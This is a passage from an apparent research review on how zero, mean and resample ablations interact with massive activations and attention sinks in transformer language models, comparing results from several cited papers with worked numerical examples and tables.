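| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 6.90 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 | 2.3 |
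| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 | 0.11 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 0.005 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 | 0.005 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 | −0.002 |

Replacing massive activations with their means is harmless almost everywhere, but the effect of zeroing them ranges from total collapse to nothing. Because zeroing sometimes has no effect, a large magnitude does not establish that a model needs the value. Zeroing raises Mistral-7B's perplexity to 26 million, far more than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. A model with no information at all could do much better by spreading its probability evenly over the vocabulary, so the ablated model must be confidently wrong, and losing useful information can't fully explain the result.

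Owen and colleagues call massive activations "detrimental" if removing them raises perplexity, which is the opposite of the word's ordinary meaning. Their finding that not all massive activations are detrimental therefore means that some models can do without them.

They found no clear way to predict which models break. Most of the barely affected models have no gated MLPs (in which one set of neuron activations multiplies another), but Falcon-7B also has none and degrades moderately, while Phi-4 has them and barely changes. Size doesn't predict it either. In the Gemma-3 family, zeroing raises perplexity from 9.79 to 10.21 in the 1B model, from 6.88 to 172.25 in the 4B model, and from 5.49 to only 5.52 in the 12B model.

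The closest thing to a pattern is that zeroing tends to do more damage when the massive activations appear suddenly in early layers, stay constant through the middle layers and vanish suddenly at the end. LLaMA2-7B fits this description, whereas in Falcon-2-11B the values rise in several steps across the intermediate layers. Gemma-7B is an exception, because zeroing is catastrophic even though its largest activations spike in the last layer.

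This pattern may arise partly because Owen and colleagues zeroed the values at only one layer. If later layers write more large values into the same entries, they may partly restore what the ablation removed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found something similar in Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B, where massive activations develop in more than one stage. Removing one stage only partly reversed the effect on the model's internal states, while removing all the stages eliminated it. A small gap in Falcon-2-11B could therefore mean that the model rebuilds the constant, rather than that it doesn't need one. Zeroing the same entries at every layer would help separate the two explanations.

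The effect of zeroing in Gemma-2 also depends on where it is applied. Oh and colleagues found almost no loss of benchmark accuracy in this family when they zeroed the weights behind the largest neuron activations, or even all the neurons in the same MLP. Yet zeroing massive activations in the residual stream raises Gemma-2-2B's perplexity more than twelvefold. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each MLP before adding it to the stream, which may compensate for changes inside the MLP but can't compensate in the same way for a value overwritten after the addition.

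Without a BOS token, Gemma-2-9B has no massive activations and its perplexity rises from 6.38 to 122.60. Keeping the token but zeroing its massive activations raises perplexity only to 7.09. Most of the harm from omitting the token must therefore come from something other than the loss of massive activations, such as the model's unfamiliarity with text that starts without a BOS token.

Without a BOS token, replacing massive activations with their means raises perplexity in two cases, from 8.47 to 9.00 in Gemma-3-4B and from 14.35 to 14.91 in Gemma-3-12B. Zeroing them in the 12B model raises perplexity to 15.87, so using the means increases loss by more than a third as much as zeroing does. In these models, massive activations also appear on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". One average for all tokens after the first may fit many of them poorly. If so, the result reflects the choice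 of reference set as much as any need for the activations to vary.

### What happens at values between full strength and removal

Zero and mean ablation each test only one replacement value. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead varied one number continuously in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They did this in the normalised input to the second layer's MLP, which produces the massive activations. In their main example, entry 894 of this input was 8.81 on the first token, while every other entry had a magnitude below 2. They call entry 894 a gating channel.

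The MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input. If one entry x is very large and the others stay fixed, the output therefore grows with its square:

output(x) ≈ x² · y*

The vector y* depends only on the MLP's weights. For entry 894, it lies almost entirely along one column of the MLP's output matrix, and that column has a few very large entries. Mao and colleagues checked this by feeding random vectors into the MLP. Moving a vector's largest value into entry 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other entries did not.

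They then took ten ordinary sentences and overwrote entry 894 on the first token with a range of values. In the next layer they measured the sink score, the average share of attention the first token receives.

| Value of entry 894 | Sink score |
|---|---|
| 8.81 (unmodified) | 0.89 |
| −2.5 and above | about 0.89 |
| −7.5 and below | about 0.46 |

The sink thus disappears abruptly rather than gradually. Zero lies on the upper plateau, so zeroing this entry leaves the sink intact, as would replacing it with its mean. Both ablations would make the sink look independent of the entry, although a sufficiently negative value removes much of the sink. Zero is a mild replacement for the channel that triggers massive activations in this model, though it is a drastic one for the massive activations themselves in LLaMA2.

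The sweep also qualifies the claim that a single channel controls massive activations. If the sink survives when entry 894 is zero, the rest of the first token's input is apparently enough to sustain it. The lower score of 0.46 is above zero partly because the first position can attend only to itself and the next few have few other tokens to attend to. Spreading attention evenly over a ten-token sentence would give 0.29. Mao and colleagues measured attention in one layer, so loss may not change as sharply as the sink score.

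Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, report that weakening the first token's special state can help a model, even though removing that state would break it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, where massive activations emerge at layer 7, to follow instructions. They then tested it on five benchmarks while zeroing different shares of the first token's input to attention in later layers, starting with the entries that have the largest learned scales in the normalisation layer.

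| Share of entries masked | Mean accuracy without further training |
|---|---|
| None | 64.43% |
| 10% | 64.91% |
| 30% | 64.88% |
| 50% | 64.74% |
| 70% | 64.63% |
| All | 37.89% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the sink is useful but too rigid, so weakening it moderately lets attention adapt better to the input. When they fine-tuned the model with all the entries masked from the start, accuracy reached 62.24%. Most of the collapse at full masking therefore comes from removing the state without letting the model adapt.

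The effect of masking depends on which entries are masked. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, the unmasked model scored 80.30%. Masking half the entries, selected by learned scale, raised this to 81.03%, but masking the same number selected by activation size reduced it to 49.24%, about the level of guessing. The helpful mask therefore presumably spares most of the massive activations and helps by weakening other parts of the first token's state. This is compatible with the finding that the model needs the large constant.

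The evidence for the collapse is much stronger than for the benefit. The average gain was at most half a percentage point in Qwen3-4B. When Shi and colleagues applied the mask to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without further training, accuracy fell slightly on all five benchmarks.

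## When does a mean or resampled value preserve the first token's special state?

A mean preserves the first token's large constant only if that token is averaged separately from the others. "Mean ablation" refers to several procedures, some of which remove the constant almost as completely as zeroing does.

### Per-position and pooled means

Most components produce one output per token, so n reference texts of T tokens each give n × T outputs. A per-position mean averages the outputs at each position across texts, which gives T replacement values. A pooled mean averages all the outputs into a single value and uses it at every position. The *ablation activations* code in auto_circuit, a software library for ablating transformers, lists the two as separate options.

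Suppose an early MLP writes 2,500 into one entry of the residual stream at position zero and about 0 into that entry at every other position. In a 1,024-token context, the mean pooled over positions is 2,500 / 1,024, or about 2.4.

| Replacement | Value at position zero | Value at each later position |
|---|---|---|
| None (real output) | 2,500 | about 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Per-position mean | 2,500 | about 0 |
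| Pooled mean | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Using the pooled mean removes 99.9% of the first token's value and adds about twelve times a typical entry of 0.2 to every other token. It therefore acts like zero ablation on the first token, where the constant matters.

The small value added at the other positions also has an effect, because RMSNorm enlarges it. If the vector has 4,096 entries and the others have a magnitude of 0.2, RMSNorm turns 2.4 into about 12 at every position. In the intact model, this entry is about 64 on the first token after normalisation and about 0 on the rest, so attention heads can use it to find their sink. After pooled-mean ablation, the entry is the same on all tokens, so heads can no longer use it to identify the first.

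The pooled mean is larger when the texts are shorter. It is 0.6 for texts of 4,096 tokens and 167 for 15-token prompts. After normalisation, an entry of 167 outweighs everything else in the vector, so every token would look much like the first one.

Pooling over all positions can also hide the constant from a researcher who checks for it in advance. The ratio 1 + (mean / standard deviation)² predicts how much zero and mean ablation should disagree. The example has a pooled mean of 2.4 and a pooled standard deviation of about 78, so its ratio is 1.001, which suggests that the two methods will agree. The ratio for the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B is about 330 when computed at position zero alone.

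A third kind of mean averages over positions within one text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, replaced the first token's state in Llama-3.2-3B with the average state of tokens in the middle of the same prompt. They measured how much information about absolute position the attention scores of the first five tokens contained, after removing the mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. Replacing the state at one layer reduced this measure by 22%, but replacing it at every layer raised it by 28%. They attribute the rise to the replacement varying between prompts, whereas the first token's state is normally constant. They did not measure loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a mean harms prediction.

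### When the mean equals the real value

If every text begins with the same BOS token, the first token's state is the same in every text, because that token can attend only to itself. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this on eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the state's standard deviation across prompts was exactly zero at every layer they measured. In the middle layers, the norm of this state was about fourteen times that of later tokens.

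A per-position mean at position zero then equals the real value, and so does a value resampled from position zero of another text. Neither ablation changes anything at that position, so it adds nothing to the ablation loss gap, whether or not the model depends on the first token's special state.

This limits what some of the earlier mean ablations can show. Sun, Chen and colleagues left out the BOS token, so the first token differed between texts, and replacing its massive activations with their means tested whether variation in them matters. Owen and colleagues included the BOS token in their main experiment. In a model such as GPT-2, whose massive activations occur only on the first token, their mean ablation should replace each value with itself, apart from rounding. The unchanged perplexity therefore follows from the set-up and is not further evidence that variation is unimportant.

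In models without a BOS token, such as Qwen-2.5-3B, the state at position zero depends on the first word of the text. Ruscio and colleagues changed only that word across 300 prompts and recorded what sink heads wrote at a later position. The identity of the first word explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the output's main direction in two heads of layer 5, but only 17% in a third head. A per-position mean would keep the large constant part of these heads' output but remove the information about which word came first.

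### Special states that move between positions

Per-position means work for the first token because it is always in the same place. They can fail when the special state also occurs on later tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues divide models into three groups:

| Where massive activations occur | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
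| First token, delimiters and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain why a delimiter such as a full stop can behave like a first token. Delimiter embeddings align closely with the learned scales of the normalisation layer, which makes their normalised vectors unusually large. As a result, many early-layer heads at a delimiter attend mostly to the delimiter itself, whatever precedes it. This resembles the situation of the first token, which can attend only to itself, and the same MLP then amplifies both.

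The position of the first full stop varies between texts. Suppose it has an entry of 1,000 and falls at position 12 in 5% of the reference texts. The mean at position 12 is then 50. Replacing the entry at that position with this mean removes 95% of its value if the token is the first full stop, but gives an ordinary word an entry 250 times the typical size.

Normalisation reverses the apparent importance of these two errors. If the other entries are 0.2, RMSNorm turns an entry of 50 into about 62, close to the maximum of 64. The full stop therefore keeps most of its special state, but the ordinary word acquires one it should not have and may start to attract attention. Spoofing would cause most of the damage in this example.

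Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over kinds of token instead of positions. They found every massive activation in 100 samples from RedPajama and separated those on the first token from those on later tokens. They then located the massive activations in each test text and replaced only those, using the mean for their group. A massive activation on a full stop is therefore replaced wherever the full stop occurs. Separating the groups matters because massive activations on the first token differ greatly in scale from those on later tokens.

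The drawback is that the replacement now depends on the input. Li and Janson call such an ablation partial, and call it total if the replacement is independent of the input. Owen and colleagues' mean ablation is partial because it still gives the model the correct locations of the massive activations. It tests whether their exact values matter, but not whether their locations do.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general way to line up texts of different lengths. Its dataset schema divides each example into spans with similar meanings, so that a researcher can compare the same span across examples. A schema that marked the first full stop as its own span would allow a separate mean for it. This is practical for prompts with a common structure, but much harder for ordinary web text.

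### Alignment in resample ablation

Resampling preserves the large constant if each token receives the component's output from the same position in another text, because the first token then receives another first token's value. If the replacement comes from a random position, the first token in the 1,024-token example receives a value near 0 in all but one of every 1,024 draws on average.

Misaligned resampling can also put the large value on the wrong token. If each position's value is drawn independently, an average of one token per text receives the full 2,500, and about 63% of texts contain at least one such token. A pooled mean instead gives every token a small fraction of that value.

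Matching positions is not enough if one text has a BOS token and the other does not. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B when the input lacked a BOS token. Resampling from such texts would therefore remove these constant activations from the three models.

Other models can rebuild the state from an ordinary word. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the sink rate at position zero with and without the BOS token, again using a threshold of 0.3. Removing the token lowered the rate from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and from 90% to 79% across all layers of Llama-3.2-1B. From the third layer of the Llama model onwards, however, the rate was 91% with or without the token. A missing BOS token would therefore matter mainly in the first two layers of this Llama model, but throughout Mistral.

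Ruscio and colleagues report a conflicting result for Llama-3.2-1B, in which the sink at position zero disappeared when they replaced BOS with a random uncommon token. The results may differ because of which layers each group measured. The recovery that Peng and colleagues observed seems more typical of Llama models, because it agrees with the vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. In all seven of their Llama and Qwen models, nearly every token developed massive activations in the first position but rarely in later ones.

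Adding a BOS token can also remove the special state from another token. Oh and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B a sentence beginning with "Summer". That word had massive activations, but lost them when a BOS token was placed before it. The first full stop kept its massive activations. A reference value recorded on "Summer" without BOS is therefore a poor substitute for its value with BOS.

When the replacement text is shorter than the original, Li and Janson add padding tokens at its start. They use GPT-2, which has a separate learned vector for each position, so identical padding tokens still have different representations. Repeating the starting token may be less safe in models that encode position only by rotating queries and keys. In such a model, identical tokens at the start attend only to copies of themselves, and averaging their identical values gives every copy the same state. Peng and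 colleagues found that starting with eight BOS tokens instead of one raised Llama-3.2-1B's loss from 3.22 to 3.92, excluding the loss on the repeated tokens.

### Leaving position zero out of the ablation

In their zero ablations, Li and Janson set a component's output to zero at every position except the first, which always holds the same padding token in their experiments. They regard this position as "a structural part of the architecture" because heads may use it as a sink. In optimal ablation, they also keep the component's real output at this position and optimise constants only for later ones.

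Their mean ablation also leaves position zero unchanged, because the mean there is the real value, and their resampling starts at position one. So none of their importance scores, including those for zero ablation, measure what a component does at the BOS position. An early MLP could write an essential constant there and still receive a low score.

The exemption covers only what a component writes at position zero. If a sink head reads from the first token and adds something to the tenth, zeroing the head still removes that addition. The exemption is reasonable for Li and Janson's purpose of measuring how much a component's information about the input contributes to the predictions, since a fixed state contains no such information. It is less suitable for testing whether a housekeeping component reduces loss, because the fixed state may be the component's whole contribution.

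### The reference data

A mean keeps whatever the reference texts have in common, which is why Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also computed a separate mean for each sentence template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

Mean ablation can preserve a special state on templated prompts that it would not preserve on ordinary text. If every prompt has its first full stop at position 9, the per-position mean keeps the massive activation there. Over web pages, where the position of the first full stop varies, the mean would spread the activation across many positions. A housekeeping component could therefore look harmless to ablate on the templated task and important on general text, even though the model and the formula for the mean are the same.

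Open-ended text makes a suitable reference set hard to build. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads in models trained to reason through mathematics problems, where prompts differ in length, meaning and stage of reasoning. In its pilot test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, per-position mean ablation often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads. A position such as 300 has no common role in these texts, so a separate mean for it adds little to a pooled mean of the later tokens. Position zero is the clear exception, and a separate mean for it would preserve most of the first token's state.

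The number of reference texts matters too. If a mean comes from n independent texts, the quadratic estimate of the ablation loss gap becomes

½ tr(HS) × (1 + 1/n)

When the mean is taken over one text, the gap equals the resample gap, and as more texts are added it approaches the mean gap. If prompts differ in length, late positions may have very few examples even when the whole set is large. Li and Janson used 20,000 samples but noticed that the "mean" at the end of the longest prompt would be that prompt's own activation, which could reveal the input it was meant to hide. They therefore pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

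For positions beyond the longest reference prompt, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a mean over all positions as the replacement. If that mean includes position zero, part of the first token's constant enters the replacement for later tokens. In a 20-token prompt, a first-token entry of 2,500 would add 125 to the mean. Li and Janson's pooled value avoids this problem because it excludes the first token.

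### What a paper needs to state

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes an ablation in terms of six choices, including the replacement value and the positions where it applies. Researchers can specify all six without revealing whether they pooled the mean. To make a mean-ablation result interpretable, they also need to state which positions or kinds of token share an average, how they align texts of different lengths, and whether both the reference and test texts start with BOS. They should also say whether the ablation changes position zero, where the reference texts come from, and how many there are.

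*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports most of these details. It averages activations at each token position over a large set of arithmetic problems separate from the test problems, and applies the means with the same alignment. Its circuit test leaves all attention heads, and the MLP neurons before layer 16, unchanged, so a large constant written by an early MLP would remain whichever mean the researchers used.

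A paper that ablates a housekeeping component could also report the largest entries at position zero before and after the ablation. A fall from 2,500 to 2.4 would show that mean ablation had removed the constant.

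## What exactly is removed when an attention sink is ablated?

Ablating an attention sink can mean changing any of four things: the sink token's value vector, the attention weight on that token, the whole output of a head that attends to it, or the token's entry in the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them for every new token. These ablations can do very different amounts of damage to the same head, because some remove what the head writes and others change where it attends.

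### Four ablations of one head

Suppose a head gives weight a to a sink token whose value vector is v. Let r be the output the head would have if the sink were absent and the other tokens' weights were scaled up to sum to one. The head's actual output is then

o = a·v + (1 − a)·r

Zeroing the sink's value changes the head's output by −a·v. Masking the sink before the softmax changes the output from o to r, a difference of a·(r − v). Zeroing the whole head changes the output by −o. Evicting the token from the cache has the same effect as masking it in every head and every layer.

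For example, suppose the sink has an attention score of 8 and three ordinary tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the sink a weight of 0.996, and the ordinary tokens share the remaining 0.004. Suppose the ordinary tokens' values are 4, −2 and 6. The table shows the output when the sink's value is near zero and when it is of ordinary size.

| Ablation | Output if sink value is 0.05 | Output if sink value is −3 |
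|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | −2.98 |
| Zero the sink's value | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mask or evict the sink | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Zero the whole head | 0 | 0 |
| Force all attention onto the sink | 0.05 | −3.00 |

When the sink's value is near zero, masking the sink changes the head's output about 53 times as much as zeroing the value does. Before masking, the head puts almost all its attention on the sink and so writes almost nothing. Masking multiplies the weight on every other token by 269, so the head writes a full-strength average of those tokens' values.

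"Removing attention to the sink" is ambiguous. Setting the sink's attention weight to zero after the softmax is equivalent to zeroing the sink's value vector if the other weights are left alone, but equivalent to masking the sink before the softmax if they are rescaled to sum to one.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1 − a as an implicit gate. When v is close to zero, the head's output is approximately (1 − a)·r, so the attention on the sink controls the size of the head's output. In the example, the gate is 0.004, and masking the sink raises it to 1.

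### Zeroing the sink token's value

Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value vector in two Qwen3 models, either in every head or only in heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.75. They measured accuracy on nine benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Model | Heads with zeroed value | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average of nine |
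|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 75.42 | 74.97 | 87.64 | 70.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | Strong sink heads | 75.46 | 76.32 | 87.87 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 50.27 | 61.02 | 87.57 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 79.05 | 78.84 | 82.41 | 66.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | Strong sink heads | 79.05 | 79.78 | 81.80 | 67.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 74.67 | 75.76 | 81.73 | 65.90 |

In strong sink heads, the first token's value vector has little effect on scores on these benchmarks. We would expect this if those heads attend to the token to avoid writing anything to the residual stream.

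Fu and colleagues also call the drop from zeroing all heads negligible. That fits the 14B model's average, but not the 8B model, which lost 25 points on MMLU. Since zeroing the strong sink heads did no harm, most of this damage probably comes from the heads below the threshold. Those heads give the first token less attention but apparently make more use of its value. The GSM8K scores barely moved, so the dependence on that value also varies by task.

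The intervention came after the model had filled its cache, so the prompt's internal states were presumably computed with the original value. Zeroing the value from the start of the forward pass might do more damage. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than loss, because a model can become less confident without changing its answers.

### Removing the token from attention or from the cache

The best-known sink ablation came from an engineering problem. A model that processes an endless stream of text has to discard old cache entries. Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that keeping only the most recent entries fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. With a 1,024-token cache, LLaMA2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book when it kept only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020. The difference in loss against the true labels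 is 6.9 nats per token.

Replacing the four original tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but it hardly mattered which ones.

This huge gap is compatible with the small effect of zeroing the value in strong sink heads. Eviction forces every sink head to spread its attention over ordinary tokens, so each head adds content it would normally suppress, and later layers receive the altered stream. Much of the damage could be spoofing, in the sense used earlier. But eviction also deletes any useful constant in the sink's value, and we can't separate the two effects using perplexity alone.

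A less drastic way to reduce the attention weight is to alter the sink's key. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) zeroed only the largest entry of the sink token's key in two models that process video, audio and text together. This greatly reduced attention to the sink across layers. Accuracy on DailyOmni, a benchmark of questions about videos, fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% in SALMONN2+.

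Yoo and colleagues conclude that sink keys carry functional information. This is true in the sense that the key determines where the head's spare attention goes. But the result doesn't show that the sink's value contains useful information, because diverting attention to ordinary tokens could cause the same drop even if that value were exactly zero.

Removing the first word is also different from removing the sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) zeroed the first token's embedding but kept its positional vector, and 99.7% of the usual attention to that position remained. When they instead gave the first token the second token's positional vector, only 3.0% remained. So the sink in GPT-2 depends on the position rather than the word, which fits the line-break result. They measured how these interventions affected attention, but not how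 they affected loss.

### Zeroing whole heads

Zeroing a head removes both the sink's contribution to its output, a·v, and the contribution from the other tokens, (1 − a)·r. A head that gives 80% of its attention to a null sink still writes 0.2r, which may affect the loss.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how well sink attention identifies heads that a model can do without. They compared twelve scores, based on attention weights, value vectors or head outputs, in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each input, they zeroed every head whose score crossed a threshold, so the zeroed heads varied between inputs. They looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

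| Model | Chosen by attention to first token | Best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The most reliable score was the average size of a head's output relative to other heads in the same layer. It was among the top three scores for 13 of the 14 models. This makes sense for zero ablation, because replacing a small output with zero is a small change.

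The gap between 4.6% and 12.2% somewhat overstates the advantage of looking beyond attention weights. It compares one score with the best of eleven others on the same benchmark, and noise tends to inflate the best result.

The poor results for OLMo-2 are also weak evidence about strong sinks. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at an average first-token weight of 0.077. Many of the selected heads may therefore have given the first token less than a tenth of their attention, and would barely qualify as sink heads.

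A housekeeping component can also have a large output. A head that adds the same large vector to every token would count as active when measured by output size, although its output carries no information about the text.

A head can be idle on one kind of text and active on another. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a clear example in head 25 of layer 16 (L16H25) in Llama 2-7B. On Wikipedia text, this head puts most of its attention on the first token, and zeroing its output hardly changes the loss. On GitHub code, it attends elsewhere, and zeroing its output raises the loss significantly.

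Averaging the loss over mixed text can hide the effect of such a head. Suppose zeroing it added 0.2 to the loss per token on code and nothing on prose. Its ablation loss gap would be 0.2 on a corpus of code but only 0.01 on a corpus with 5% code, where the head could easily seem useless. The label "sink head" therefore applies to a head on a given input, and a researcher who removes a head because it is idle on Wikipedia may make the model worse at programming.

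Yoo and colleagues found a more puzzling pattern when they removed individual heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and measured accuracy on AVHBench, which tests whether visual input leads a model to report sounds that aren't there, or audio leads it to report sights that aren't there.

| Head | Average attention to sink | Change in accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +1.36 points |
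| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +1.14 points |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.70 points |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.76 points |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.68 points |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.91 points |

Heads with almost the same sink score had opposite effects when removed, and the head with the highest score in the table was one of the most harmful to remove. High attention to a sink is therefore not enough to show that a head is redundant.

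Yoo and colleagues take the result as evidence that the sink's value has a function of its own, but this does not follow, because they removed the whole head. A head with a sink score of 0.78 gives 22% of its attention to other tokens on average, and it may behave like L16H25, which is idle on most inputs and essential on a few. Zeroing only the sink's value in these six heads would test the claim directly. The table also shows selected heads on one benchmark, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

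### Doing nothing or broadcasting

These ablations can help decide whether a head uses its sink to do nothing or to broadcast a vector to many positions.

Guo and colleagues show how a do-nothing sink can arise in a small transformer. They trained it on sequences in which the next character usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, the character before the trigger is repeated. The MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the attention head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attends to the character before it. Everywhere else, the head attends to the BOS token, whose value vector is very small.

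They explain this through mutual reinforcement during training. When the head's contribution would only worsen a prediction, the head does better to attend to the token with the smallest value. The more attention that token receives, the more its remaining value interferes with predictions, so training shrinks the value further. In a simplified version of the model where the sink's value is small and constant, they prove that the sink's lead in attention score grows like half the logarithm of training time. The explanation requires only that the head be useless on some inputs.

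Fesser and colleagues prove a bound that makes the do-nothing account easier to test. If a head gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For example, if ε is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and V is 10, the sink's value vector has a length of at most about 0.2. A head that attends strongly to one token and writes almost nothing must therefore have a value vector close to zero at that token. Its output cannot be that small because large values cancel out.

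Under the do-nothing account, zeroing the sink's value or replacing it with the sink's value from another input should change little, while masking the sink or giving it an ordinary token's value should do damage. Under the broadcast account, zeroing the value should do damage. Replacing it with the value from another input should do a lot of damage if the vector carries information about the particular input, but little if the head sends roughly the same vector every time. Masking should do damage under both accounts, so neither cache eviction nor the key experiment can distinguish them.

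Fesser and colleagues tested these predictions in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In the do-nothing task, a head had to add something to some tokens and nothing to the rest. In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to pick one of 32 random vectors and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The table gives the mean squared error on each task.

| Ablation | Do-nothing task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
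|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Zero the sink's value | 0.019 | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.01 |
| Mask the sink | 0.14 | 0.59 | 2.27 |

The do-nothing head behaved as predicted. It gave the sink 99.3% of its attention when it had nothing to add and 1.2% otherwise, and the sink's value vector was about 1/125 the size of an ordinary one. Replacing the sink's value vector with its value vector from another input was bound to be harmless in this experiment, because the sink token was the same in every sequence.

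In the second layer of the broadcast model, the sink's value carried the message. When it was replaced with the value from another input, the model's error against that input's answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23. In the first layer, zeroing the value did even more damage than in the second, but another input's value worked almost as well as the right one. The first layer's sink would therefore rank as more important under zero ablation, although its value is mostly interchangeable between inputs.

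In pretrained vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found sinks of both kinds. They measured how much each intervention changed the model's final representation of the image, not its loss. Zeroing sinks with small values had little effect, as the do-nothing account predicts. Zeroing sinks with values of ordinary size had a larger effect, but replacing the value with the head's mean sink value, or with the value from another image, changed the representation much less. The vector these sinks broadcast was therefore largely the same for every image.

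An attention sink that broadcasts a nearly fixed vector is still a housekeeping component, because the vector carries little information about the input. Unlike a do-nothing sink, it supplies a constant that the model may need.

For language models, the evidence supports the do-nothing account more clearly in strong sink heads than in other heads. In Qwen3, removing the first token's value from strong sink heads does not reduce accuracy. Zeroing it in all heads does cause damage, which suggests that weaker sink heads use the value, but zeroing alone can't show whether it serves as a constant or carries information. Replacing it with the first-token value from another text would help distinguish the two only in models without a fixed BOS token.

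### Image generators

Sinks also appear in diffusion transformers, which generate an image by gradually removing noise and let every token attend to every other. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model. They masked the token that received the most attention in each head of one layer, at each step. Over 553 prompts, a standard score for how well the image matches the text changed by −0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. Sweeps that changed the sink's value vector instead of its attention weight also had no detectable effect on this score.

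The images did differ from the originals, by an average of 0.19 on a perceptual scale where 0 means identical. In a separate test that masked the same token in every head, the difference was 0.35 for the most-attended token and 0.05 for a random one.

Measuring how well an image matches its prompt is like scoring loss against true labels, while comparing it with the intact model's image is like scoring against the intact model's predictions. Removing the sink does little harm to the prompt match but clearly changes the image. Wu and Summa also found a limit to how dispensable the sink is. When they masked 10 or 50 sink tokens, a model trained to predict human preferences rated the images lower than when they masked the same number of random tokens.

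This is weak evidence about language models, because the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 are much milder. Even in the layer where attention was most concentrated, the top token received only about 9.5% of it on average. Removing a weight of 0.095 multiplies the other weights by 1.1, compared with 269 in the softmax example, so a small effect is unsurprising.

### Ablating a head to its resting state

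All the ablations so far change or remove the sink. BOS ablation keeps the sink and removes only the head's activity, by forcing all of its attention onto the BOS token. The head then outputs the BOS token's value, which is roughly its output when it is inactive. Stolfo and colleagues used this method on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In most contexts these heads have nothing to copy and tend to attend to BOS.

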